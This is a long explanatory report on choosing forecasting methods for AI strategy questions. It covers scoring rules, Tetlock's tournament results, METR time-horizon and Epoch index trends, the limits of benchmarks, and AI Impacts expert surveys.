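# Choosing forecasting methods for questions about AI strategy

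## What kinds of question does AI strategy ask, and how is a forecast scored?

AI forecasting means estimating dates, quantities or probabilities for future developments in artificial intelligence. Governments use these forecasts when writing laws and funding research, AI companies when deciding how much computing power to buy, and charities when choosing what to support. The forecasters include AI researchers, economists, hobbyists with good track records on public forecasting websites and, more recently, AI systems. They borrow their methods from older fields such as meteorology, economics and intelligence analysis. A method that works well on one kind of question can be nearly useless on another.

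Most questions that planners bring to forecasters are of three kinds. Capability questions are about what AI systems will be able to do and when, such as the year in which an AI system will first complete, unaided, half of a set of software projects that would each take a skilled engineer two weeks. Deployment questions are about the use of AI and its effects, such as whether American call centres will employ a fifth fewer people in 2030 than in 2025. Policy questions are about what difference an action would make, such as whether a law requiring outside testing of new models would reduce the number of serious AI incidents.

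### Capability, deployment and transformation

Forecasters who appear to contradict each other are sometimes answering different questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, separates three stages for any AI capability. The capability exists once one system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when companies have built the capability into widely used products or working routines. Transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states on a large scale.

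In their example, a computer scientist predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most valuable cognitive work, though definitions vary.) Both could be right. A laboratory might have such a system in 2030, but regulators and the laboratory's own security staff might delay its release, and employers might then need a decade to reorganise work around it. In that case, employment statistics might not move until after 2045.

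How long the gaps will be is also disputed. American manufacturing as a whole became more productive only two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI system might help with its own introduction. Sarma and colleagues conclude that planners should not count on gaps as long as the historical ones. The ChatGPT figure seems weak evidence about transformation, because opening an account is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory, but it shows that software can skip some of the delays that held back electric motors.

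The stage also determines when a planner has to act. A dangerous capability can matter before anyone sells it, so security measures depend on when it first exists. Planners can wait for labour-market data before starting a retraining programme.

### What makes a question forecastable

Scoring a forecast requires resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the predicted event happened. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser (2019) looked for old long-range forecasts to check and found many of them too vague to judge. Anyone can compare a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would be 380 parts per million in 2000 with the measurements. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder to score because it is unclear whether a machine that could only pass IQ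 tests would count.

Hedging words make this worse. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or of 90%. A useful check is to imagine asking a clairvoyant the question. If the clairvoyant would need to know what a term means before answering, the question needs more work.

Distance in time matters because forecasters improve by finding out that they were wrong. Someone forecasting a month ahead can go through dozens of rounds of prediction and correction before a single ten-year question resolves. The forecaster Nuño Sempere also worries that people who train on short questions may learn that things change more slowly than they expect, a rule that works over three months but possibly not over twenty years (*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*).

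Statistical models can be used to forecast a quantity that has been measured over time. According to Leech and Yagudin (2023), in IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?*, these models do extremely well on continuous trends when the data are plentiful, clean and fresh and the quantity is stable, but most of the world fails at least one of those conditions. Financial markets fail because traders react to predictions about them. AI benchmarks may fail in a similar way, because developers deliberately train their systems to pass these standard tests.

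Where there is no data series, a forecaster can count comparable past cases and start from the base rate, the share of them in which the event happened. Choosing the cases takes judgement. One study of the spread of nuclear weapons, described below, used 42 questions about plausible candidates over 25 years. The answer to five was yes, a base rate of 12%. Adding implausible candidates such as Iceland and Fiji would have lowered the rate and made the list less informative. AGI has no past cases, so forecasters have to rely on analogies.

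Finally, some questions are about causes, such as whether a particular law would change the chance of an event. A minister can learn little about that from a forecast that the event has a 20% chance. Causal forecasts are also harder to check, because if people act on an alarming forecast, nobody will observe what would have happened had they done nothing. And countries that pass testing laws may already be more careful, so the probability of fewer incidents given that such a law passes can differ from the probability if someone causes it to pass.

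### From a vague question to a resolvable one

The question "Will the leading AI labs let outsiders test their models before release in 2028?" needs rules for what counts as "leading" and as "let outsiders test". The simplest rule for "leading" is a list of company names, but a newcomer may overtake every firm on it, and whoever writes the list may leave out important Chinese labs. Sempere and colleagues instead counted a lab as leading if, within the last two years, it had carried out a training run using at least a hundredth as much computing power as the largest run up to that time. The rule for "let outsiders test" might be that the lab and a named outside body both publish a statement, dated before the release, that testing took place.

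A stranger could now settle the question, but it has moved away from what the planner wanted to know, which was presumably whether the most dangerous models get serious independent scrutiny. The factor of 100 includes firms that are well behind. A lab that led through clever methods but used little computing power would be left out. A hurried afternoon of testing would count, and by 2028 the records of training runs may not be public. One partial remedy, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology has tried, is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index. This takes more work, and some ideas, such as AI "disempowering humanity", stay ambiguous however many questions one writes.

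### The methods in brief

- Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to a measured series, such as the computing power behind the largest models, and extending it forward.
- An expert survey collects dates or probabilities from specialists, who usually answer once and separately.
- The Delphi method repeats an anonymous survey over several rounds, with a summary of the group's answers and reasons in between.
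- In a prediction market people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability.
- A forecasting platform, such as the website Metaculus, collects, scores and pools stated probabilities without any trading.
- An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with a search tool and a fixed research procedure, that produces probabilities.
- A causal model sets out how some quantities affect others, so that an analyst can change one and work out the effect on the rest.
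- Scenarios are worked-out accounts of several possible futures, against which planners test their plans.
- Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that nobody is yet tracking.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose Ana and Ben forecast whether a certain AI model will pass a medical examination by 30 June. Ana puts the chance at 90% and Ben at 60%. The Brier score is (p − y)², the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Lower is better on both scores.

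| Forecast | Brier, model passes | Brier, model fails | Log, model passes | Log, model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Ben, 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Someone who always answered 50% would get 0.25 on the Brier score and 0.69 on the logarithmic score whatever happened.

Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted a rule under which forecasters could not improve their scores by misstating their beliefs. If Ben believes the probability is q and announces p, his expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q. The absolute difference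 between p and y lacks this property. A forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for announcing 70% but only 0.30 for announcing 100%.

The two scores differ most in how they treat overconfidence. A Brier score cannot exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty for putting 0% on something that then happens is infinite. Suppose nine of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave each event 99% averages 0.098 on the Brier score, better than the 0.130 of one who gave each 70%. On the logarithmic score, the 99% forecaster does worse, with 0.47 against 0.44. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so whoever runs a comparison has to choose a rule that fits the use. The website Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic one.

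Published Brier scores use two different scales, so readers comparing them need to check which one applies. Brier's original version runs from 0 to 2, but many people now use the name for half that quantity, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes. A constant 50% forecast scores 0.5 on the original scale and 0.25 on the halved one.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A calibrated forecaster's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time. Calibration is only part of accuracy. If 30 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Another forecaster says 10% for fifty of the events, of which five happen, and 50% for the rest, of which 25 happen. That forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.17, because the forecasts separate likelier events from less likely ones.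 The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a term for this separation, which statisticians call refinement.

Scores also depend on how hard the questions were. A weather forecaster may be no more skilled than someone who forecasts revolutions and still have a better average score. Muehlhauser therefore looks for a baseline forecast on the same questions, such as a simple trend extrapolation or a poll of educated laypeople, and reports that old long-range forecasting exercises seldom provide one.

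### Why a short record proves little

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent 70% forecasts will see seven come true on average, but about three times in ten the count will be below six or above eight by luck. Over 1,000 such forecasts, the share that come true will typically be within about one and a half percentage points of 70%. Related questions provide less evidence than independent ones. Twenty forecasts that all depend on the release of one AI model are closer to one test than to twenty.

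Forecasts of rare events are even harder to score. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. It will take 50 years on average to arrive, and until then people who say 0% will have a better record than people who say 2%. Even after it happens, the Brier score barely separates them. Over 49 quiet years and one disaster, the penalties add up to 0.98 for a forecaster who said 2% every year and 1.00 for one who said 0%. On the logarithmic score, the totals are about 4.9 and infinity.

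AGI is the extreme case, since it has not arrived and no forecast of its arrival date has come true. Good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions about AI is some evidence of skill, but Sarma and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to long-term, loosely defined ones. A method with few resolved forecasts may be excellent, but we can't yet tell from its record.

### What Tetlock's studies found

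Much of the evidence on human forecasters comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. For a study published as a book in 2005, he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. The experts predicted, for example, whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay the same, and whether its ruling party would keep its majority. Most of the questions with reported results were about outcomes one to five years ahead. Each question had a complete set of possible answers, so Tetlock knew what score random guessing would get.

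*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011, in Cato Unbound) reports that the average expert did slightly better than chance and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did best. Among the experts, "foxes", who drew on many sources and doubted themselves, did better than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea everywhere. Tetlock has since rejected commentators' frequent claim that the study proves experts are no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. The experts were anonymous and had little to gain from accuracy, so the study probably did not show them at their best.

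The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, aimed to forecast as well as possible. It was one of five research teams in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. The questions covered topics such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leader in Zimbabwe. Most forecasts were about events one to six months ahead.

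The project won, and its best method of pooling forecasts beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts by 60% and the other teams by 40%, according to Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues. Training, teamwork and recruiting better forecasters each produced a gain of roughly 10%, and better statistical pooling added another 35%. Each year the project put its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams, and these "superforecasters" kept their lead the following year, which luck would not explain.

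A popular claim that amateur forecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by 30% rests on an uneven comparison. Leech and Yagudin traced it to an unpublished study that pooled the amateurs' forecasts by a better method than the analysts'. A fair comparison reduced the advantage to 10%, which was not statistically significant.

Neither project reported much about longer periods. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, later scored some forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 on which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, compared with 0.057 for non-specialists. Over 10 and 25 years, the specialists also beat a baseline that used the true base rates, which nobody could have known at the time. Specialists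 had no advantage on changes to national borders (0.097 against 0.092). The samples were tiny, with four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997.

The researchers had also picked slow-changing subjects, in which fewer than a quarter of cases changed over 25 years. AI capabilities have changed faster. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 fields, the best-known models' scores rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86% in 2023. The long-range results are therefore more encouraging for questions about slow-moving institutions, such as which countries will have signed a treaty on AI by 2050, than for questions about what AI models will be able to do.

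## When does extending a trend predict AI capabilities?

AI capabilities change quickly, but some have changed at a fairly steady rate, which a forecaster can extend without knowing its cause. Trend extrapolation suits capability questions about a quantity someone already measures, and it works best over a year or two.

### Fitting and extending a curve

The forecaster first picks a data series that is relevant to the question and that someone will keep measuring, then chooses a scale on which past growth looks like a straight line. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals curves upwards on an ordinary chart but is straight on a logarithmic one, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The forecaster then fits a line to the points, extends it to the date in question and converts the result back into ordinary units.

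If a measure doubles at regular intervals, extending its trend gives h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/d), where h0 is the starting value, t is the time since the start and d is the doubling time.

The forecast also needs a range. One way to estimate it is to hide the last few years of the series, forecast them from the earlier years and measure the errors. The range should widen the further ahead the forecast looks, because the effect of a small error in the slope grows over time.

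Test scores need a different scale because they cannot pass 100%. Forecasters often convert a score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A rise from 2% to 4% takes the odds from 2:98 to 4:96, which slightly more than doubles them and adds 0.71 in log-odds. A rise from 10% to 20% also slightly more than doubles the odds, and adds 0.81. A rise from 50% to 52% adds the same two percentage points as the first rise but only 0.08 in log-odds.

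Suppose the best score on a new test goes from 2% to 4% in six months. Three years after the first score, a straight line through the percentages gives 14%, and repeated doubling gives an impossible 128%. A straight line in log-odds gives about 60%. It is still an assumption that progress will follow that line, and the line needs adjusting for some tests. Guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and mistakes in the answer key can lower the highest achievable score below 100%.

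### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known series in AI forecasting is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced it in March 2025. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure. Software engineers make timed attempts at each task, typically about four attempts per task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. AI models then attempt the same tasks, usually several times each, and a program scores the results.

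For each model, METR fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log2(t)

In this formula, p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which p is 50%, where log2(t) = α/β. If β is 0.7, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, and the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon. The method ignores how long the AI takes, so a one-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for an hour.

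In March 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of about one hour, and METR put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. Over the next twenty months, doubling every seven months would raise the horizon to 2^(20/7), or about 7 hours, while doubling every four months would raise it to 2^(20/4), or 32 hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours, much closer to the four-month projection.

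However, the first and last horizons in that comparison were measured on different tasks, because METR had added new, harder ones. On the earlier tasks, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Going from 12 hours to 27 in nine months would imply a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice the reported 3.6. Horizons measured on different sets of tasks don't form a single series, so a forecaster should compare only models that METR tested on the same set.

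### How revisions changed the slope

An earlier revision allows a cleaner comparison because METR published results from both sets of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling times, in days, changed as follows.

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
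|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| From 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The first row did not change, but METR had reused the oldest models' scores instead of re-testing them. In the second row, growth became about 20% faster, although no model had changed. The estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

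The starting year makes an even bigger difference than the tasks. The 3.6 months reported in November is about 110 days, which is within the range from the January data. Much of the faster growth was already visible in models released since 2024, so the fall from seven months to 3.6 does not mean that growth suddenly doubled during 2026.

The uncertainty grows quickly as the forecast extends further ahead. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. If the slope stays the same, time horizons would grow by a factor of 5 to 11 over one year and 23 to 113 over two years.

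### How much the human times matter

METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set and relied on estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of all 228 tasks had an expert's estimate instead of a usable measurement. These gaps affect the level of the series more than its slope. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) pointed out that if every measurement were wrong by a factor of ten, the date when models reach a given horizon would move by only about two years, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings of seven months each. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same error would move the date by one year.

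*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this. It reanalysed the trend to allow for the small number of attempts per task, failed human attempts and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the normal difference between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

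METR may have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that the reanalysis could not test for. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons have grown faster than the chart's slope suggests.

Another problem, raised by Nguyen and Fithian, is that tasks that take people longer are not always harder for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, difficulty for AI models hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability on a scale not expressed in human time, the rescaled results almost matched METR's chart. The chart may therefore track general ability on software tasks well even where its labels in minutes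 are inaccurate. They see no reason why the near-linear relationship found so far must hold for tasks longer than about 30 hours.

The choice of success rate can also change the slope. People fail at long tasks too, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. METR gives the human success rates little weight because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks, so it seems unwise to base a forecast on the 1.9-month figure.

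### Training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Some inputs to AI are easier to extrapolate than test scores. The main one is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Sarma and colleagues argue that compute trends have predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware. Companies order chips and build data centres well before they use them. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train notable models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling every five to six months.

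The same economics can show when the trend is likely to end. A training run that costs $100 million and grows fourfold a year would cost about $26 billion four years later if the price of computing stayed the same. Cheaper chips would delay the slowdown, but companies would eventually have to slow this growth. Compute alone is also a poor measure of what an AI model can do, since developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. Forecasting models that combine these trends to estimate when AGI will arrive appear later in this report.

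Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A single benchmark is usually too hard for older models or too easy for newer ones, but the index can continue with other benchmarks when one becomes too easy. It treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and it estimates both from models that took several of the benchmarks. The drawback, Nguyen and Fithian note, is that the index has no everyday unit like hours of human work.

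In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, which is about four months of progress at that rate. Epoch AI reported that the score was above the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score days later.

A high score could be a one-off jump or the start of a steeper line. Some evidence for a steeper line comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing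 research on AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. For a forecaster starting from 174, another year at 14 points gives 188, while a year at twice that rate gives 202.

### The record in other technologies

Data series on AI capabilities are short, so the best evidence about extrapolation comes from older technologies. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, used six formulas to forecast later costs from earlier data, and compared the errors. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles, performed best. A general form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did nearly as well because production tended to grow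 exponentially. Errors were larger for forecasts further ahead.

These results favour steady exponential change as a starting assumption, but they apply only partly to AI. The 62 technologies had all lasted long enough to leave good records, and their units of measurement stayed fixed. A kilowatt-hour is the same however good solar panels become, whereas METR has to write new tasks when AI models master the old ones.

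In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked past forecasts from experts and trend models against the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The trend models did better overall, though both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology. In a separate set of forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. A forecaster who distrusts a steep trend and asks experts instead may therefore get a less accurate forecast with a narrower range.

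*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored a wide range of published technology forecasts. Quantitative methods, which include trend extrapolation, were the most accurate about when something would happen, but expert forecasts contained the most events that eventually happened. The two groups of forecasts covered different questions, which may explain part of the difference. On AI, simple trend rules matched or beat people in the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament that a later section covers.

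### How benchmark trends fail

Once models solve nearly all the tasks in a benchmark, the score stops rising even if the models keep improving. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. METR released an enlarged set of tasks in January 2026, and its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, already described the set as nearly saturated. With few unsolved tasks left, time-horizon estimates become very imprecise. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours on those tasks were unreliable.

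Developers also distort the trend by training models for the tests, and test questions sometimes leak into the training data. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for correct results, works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Benchmark designers prefer these tasks too, because a computer can score them. Progress on benchmarks may therefore overstate progress on other tasks.

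METR's November update tested this by adding tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests of AI models, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are from one date, so they show that models do worse on tasks that require judgement than on checkable ones, but not whether the gap is closing.

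The gap is larger between benchmark trends and work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used Epoch's index to estimate METR's 80% horizon for recent models. These estimates were 33 times the same models' horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times their horizon on real work at Google. The OpenAI data came from *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), a study of how coding agents speed up the company's research. Naam also found that the horizon on real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the estimated horizon between June and October 2026.

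The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam compared company data with a reconstruction from another index, not with METR measurements of the same models. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If nobody can do 15% of the tasks in a workplace, a model needs to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would shorten the measured horizon a great deal. But this seems unlikely to explain all of a 33-fold gap, and anyone using METR's chart to predict how much work a company can hand over should expect a much lower figure than the chart suggests.

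Measuring usefulness directly is also difficult. METR ran a controlled trial comparing experienced software developers' work with and without AI, and found that early 2025 models slowed them down. A follow-up suggested that newer models sped developers up, but it probably understated the speed-up, because some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR now considers the method unreliable.

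Even a perfect benchmark score may only rank AI systems. Lewis (2026) argues in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* that equal steps in a score need not be equal gains in capability. For example, on a test of making scientific breakthroughs, the first success would matter far more than later improvements in the success rate. A trend can therefore predict quite accurately when AI will reach a score without showing how much that score matters.

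### When to override the trend

For a question about a measured series over the next year or two, forecasters should extend the trend by default. They need a specific reason to depart from it, and plausible arguments about the technology have a mixed record. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), ryan_greenblatt recalls reasonably compelling arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. There was no large jump, though growth did speed up, with the doubling time falling from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025.

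A later case, described in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, is harder to judge. In January 2026, when the best model's horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast the best horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, but Cotra chose 24 to allow for faster recent growth, with an 80th percentile of 40. Only a month later, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, raised the estimate to over 100 hours.

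The 27 hours reported in November is close to Cotra's first forecast, but the November tasks were harder than the older kind that Cotra's forecast covered, so the result does not show that the revision was a mistake. Cotra also doubted that METR could still measure performance on the older kind. The revision relied heavily on one very uncertain measurement, but also on evidence from outside the series. AI agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Those projects had unusually precise specifications, so they were weaker evidence about ordinary software work.

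Cotra also suggests that the curve might bend upwards, because people can split a month-long project into parts much more easily than a one-hour task. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might manage projects of almost any length. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself be a two-month task. A forecaster could check this by watching whether teams of agents finish large projects that single agents cannot.

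Good reasons to depart from the trend include a limit whose arrival can be dated, such as a training budget no company could pay, and a benchmark that has run out of hard tasks. Another is a change in the process behind the trend that shows up in several measurements, as AI's contribution to AI research may now be starting to do. A single surprising model is a reason to widen the forecast's range before changing its central estimate.

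When it is unclear which slope will hold, the forecast should cover both. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, a seven-month doubling gives about 89 hours a year later, and a 3.6-month doubling gives about 272. After four years, the faster rate gives roughly 280,000 hours, or 140 years of one person's full-time work. No one could time a person on such a task, so the series would be meaningless by then even if AI progress had continued at the same pace.

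## What do surveys of AI experts measure?

Many questions about AI, such as how close machines are to being able to do every human job, have no past measurements to extrapolate from, so planners often ask specialists instead. Researchers call this expert elicitation when they collect the answers in a structured way, as probabilities or quantities. It measures what a particular group believes, and the result depends on whom the organisers ask, how they define the event, whether they ask for a year or a probability, and how they combine the answers.

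### How the AI Impacts surveys work

The best-known surveys are by AI Impacts, a research group that asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2023, the group wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 2,778 took part.

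Most questions went to a random 5–50% of respondents, which let the organisers ask more questions and test different wordings. If two random groups give very different answers to two versions of a question, the wording is the likely cause.

One such test compares two ways of asking about dates. In the "fixed-years" version, respondents give the chance that something will happen within, say, 10, 20 and 50 years. In the "fixed-probabilities" version, they give the number of years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Someone with settled beliefs would give consistent answers to both, but the fixed-years version has tended to produce later dates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods acknowledges that framing affects answers, so the organisers keep all the versions in each new survey.

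To pool the answers, the analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three numbers, which gives that person's chance of the event happening by any given year, and then average the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%, which is different from the date the typical respondent expects. Suppose three researchers put the chance of some event by 2047 at 5%, 20% and 95%. The median is 20%, but the average is 40%, mostly because of the 95% answer.

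AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalysed the 2023 survey data using medians and combined the separate questions about automating tasks and occupations. On this analysis, the median expert gave a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 60%, which a summary such as "experts expect it around 2047" leaves out.

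### The 69-year gap

The two questions that this analysis combined produced the survey's strangest result. Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", when every occupation can be fully automated. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives these pooled dates.

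| Event | 50% date, 2022 survey | 10% date, 2023 survey | 50% date, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | 2164 | 2037 | 2116 |

Both versions of the question were about when automation would be feasible, so the 69 years between 2047 and 2116 should not include the time employers would need to adopt the technology. Sarma and colleagues interpret the gap roughly as adoption time, describing full automation as something that requires economic deployment as well as capability. But occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

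Because respondents were randomly assigned, the two groups are unlikely to have simply held different views, so the gap looks like a very large framing effect. Perhaps the word "surgeon" brings to mind obstacles that "every task" does not. People who quote the survey should give both dates, but they seldom do. The reanalysis found that the task figure had received far more coverage than the occupation figure.

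Differing definitions also make it harder to compare surveys over time. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040–2050, close to the later survey's 2047. However, their definition required machines to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is easier than the later survey's requirement of doing every task better and more cheaply. The similar dates therefore imply that the earlier group expected slower progress.

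Comparing the AI Impacts surveys with each other is safer because the wording barely changed. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the task date moved 13 years earlier and the occupation date 48 years earlier. Some of this may reflect a change in the sample, since the 2022 invitations went to authors from only two conferences, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out between the two surveys. Such large shifts in a year make these dates hard to use for planning decades ahead.

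AI can progress so quickly that a survey's forecasts are obsolete by the time they are published. For its newest survey, AI Impacts questioned over 1,000 researchers in December 2024 and published the results 21 months later, in September 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median date they gave for AI solving a major unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In the month the survey came out, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those problems, found by AI. The same delay would matter little in a survey about nuclear treaties.

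### Who answers, and who does not

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace 2024), a summary by the survey's leader, objected in a reply that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may never have opened the invitation and would have answered differently.

Suppose 15% of the experts invited to a survey respond, and half of the respondents hold some view, but only 30% of the nonrespondents do. The share among everyone invited is then 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 30%, or 33%. This is close to the nonrespondents' 30% because they make up 85% of those invited.

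AI Impacts has a fairly good reply to the concern that people with a strong prior interest in AI risk drove the results on the risk questions. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", many respondents were paid, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5% on most versions of the question. It was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

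That argument covers one source of bias. The organisers also found that people whose first degree was from Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, and that those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence earlier. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Only about a tenth of the researchers invited were women, so their lower response rate could not have shifted the totals much.

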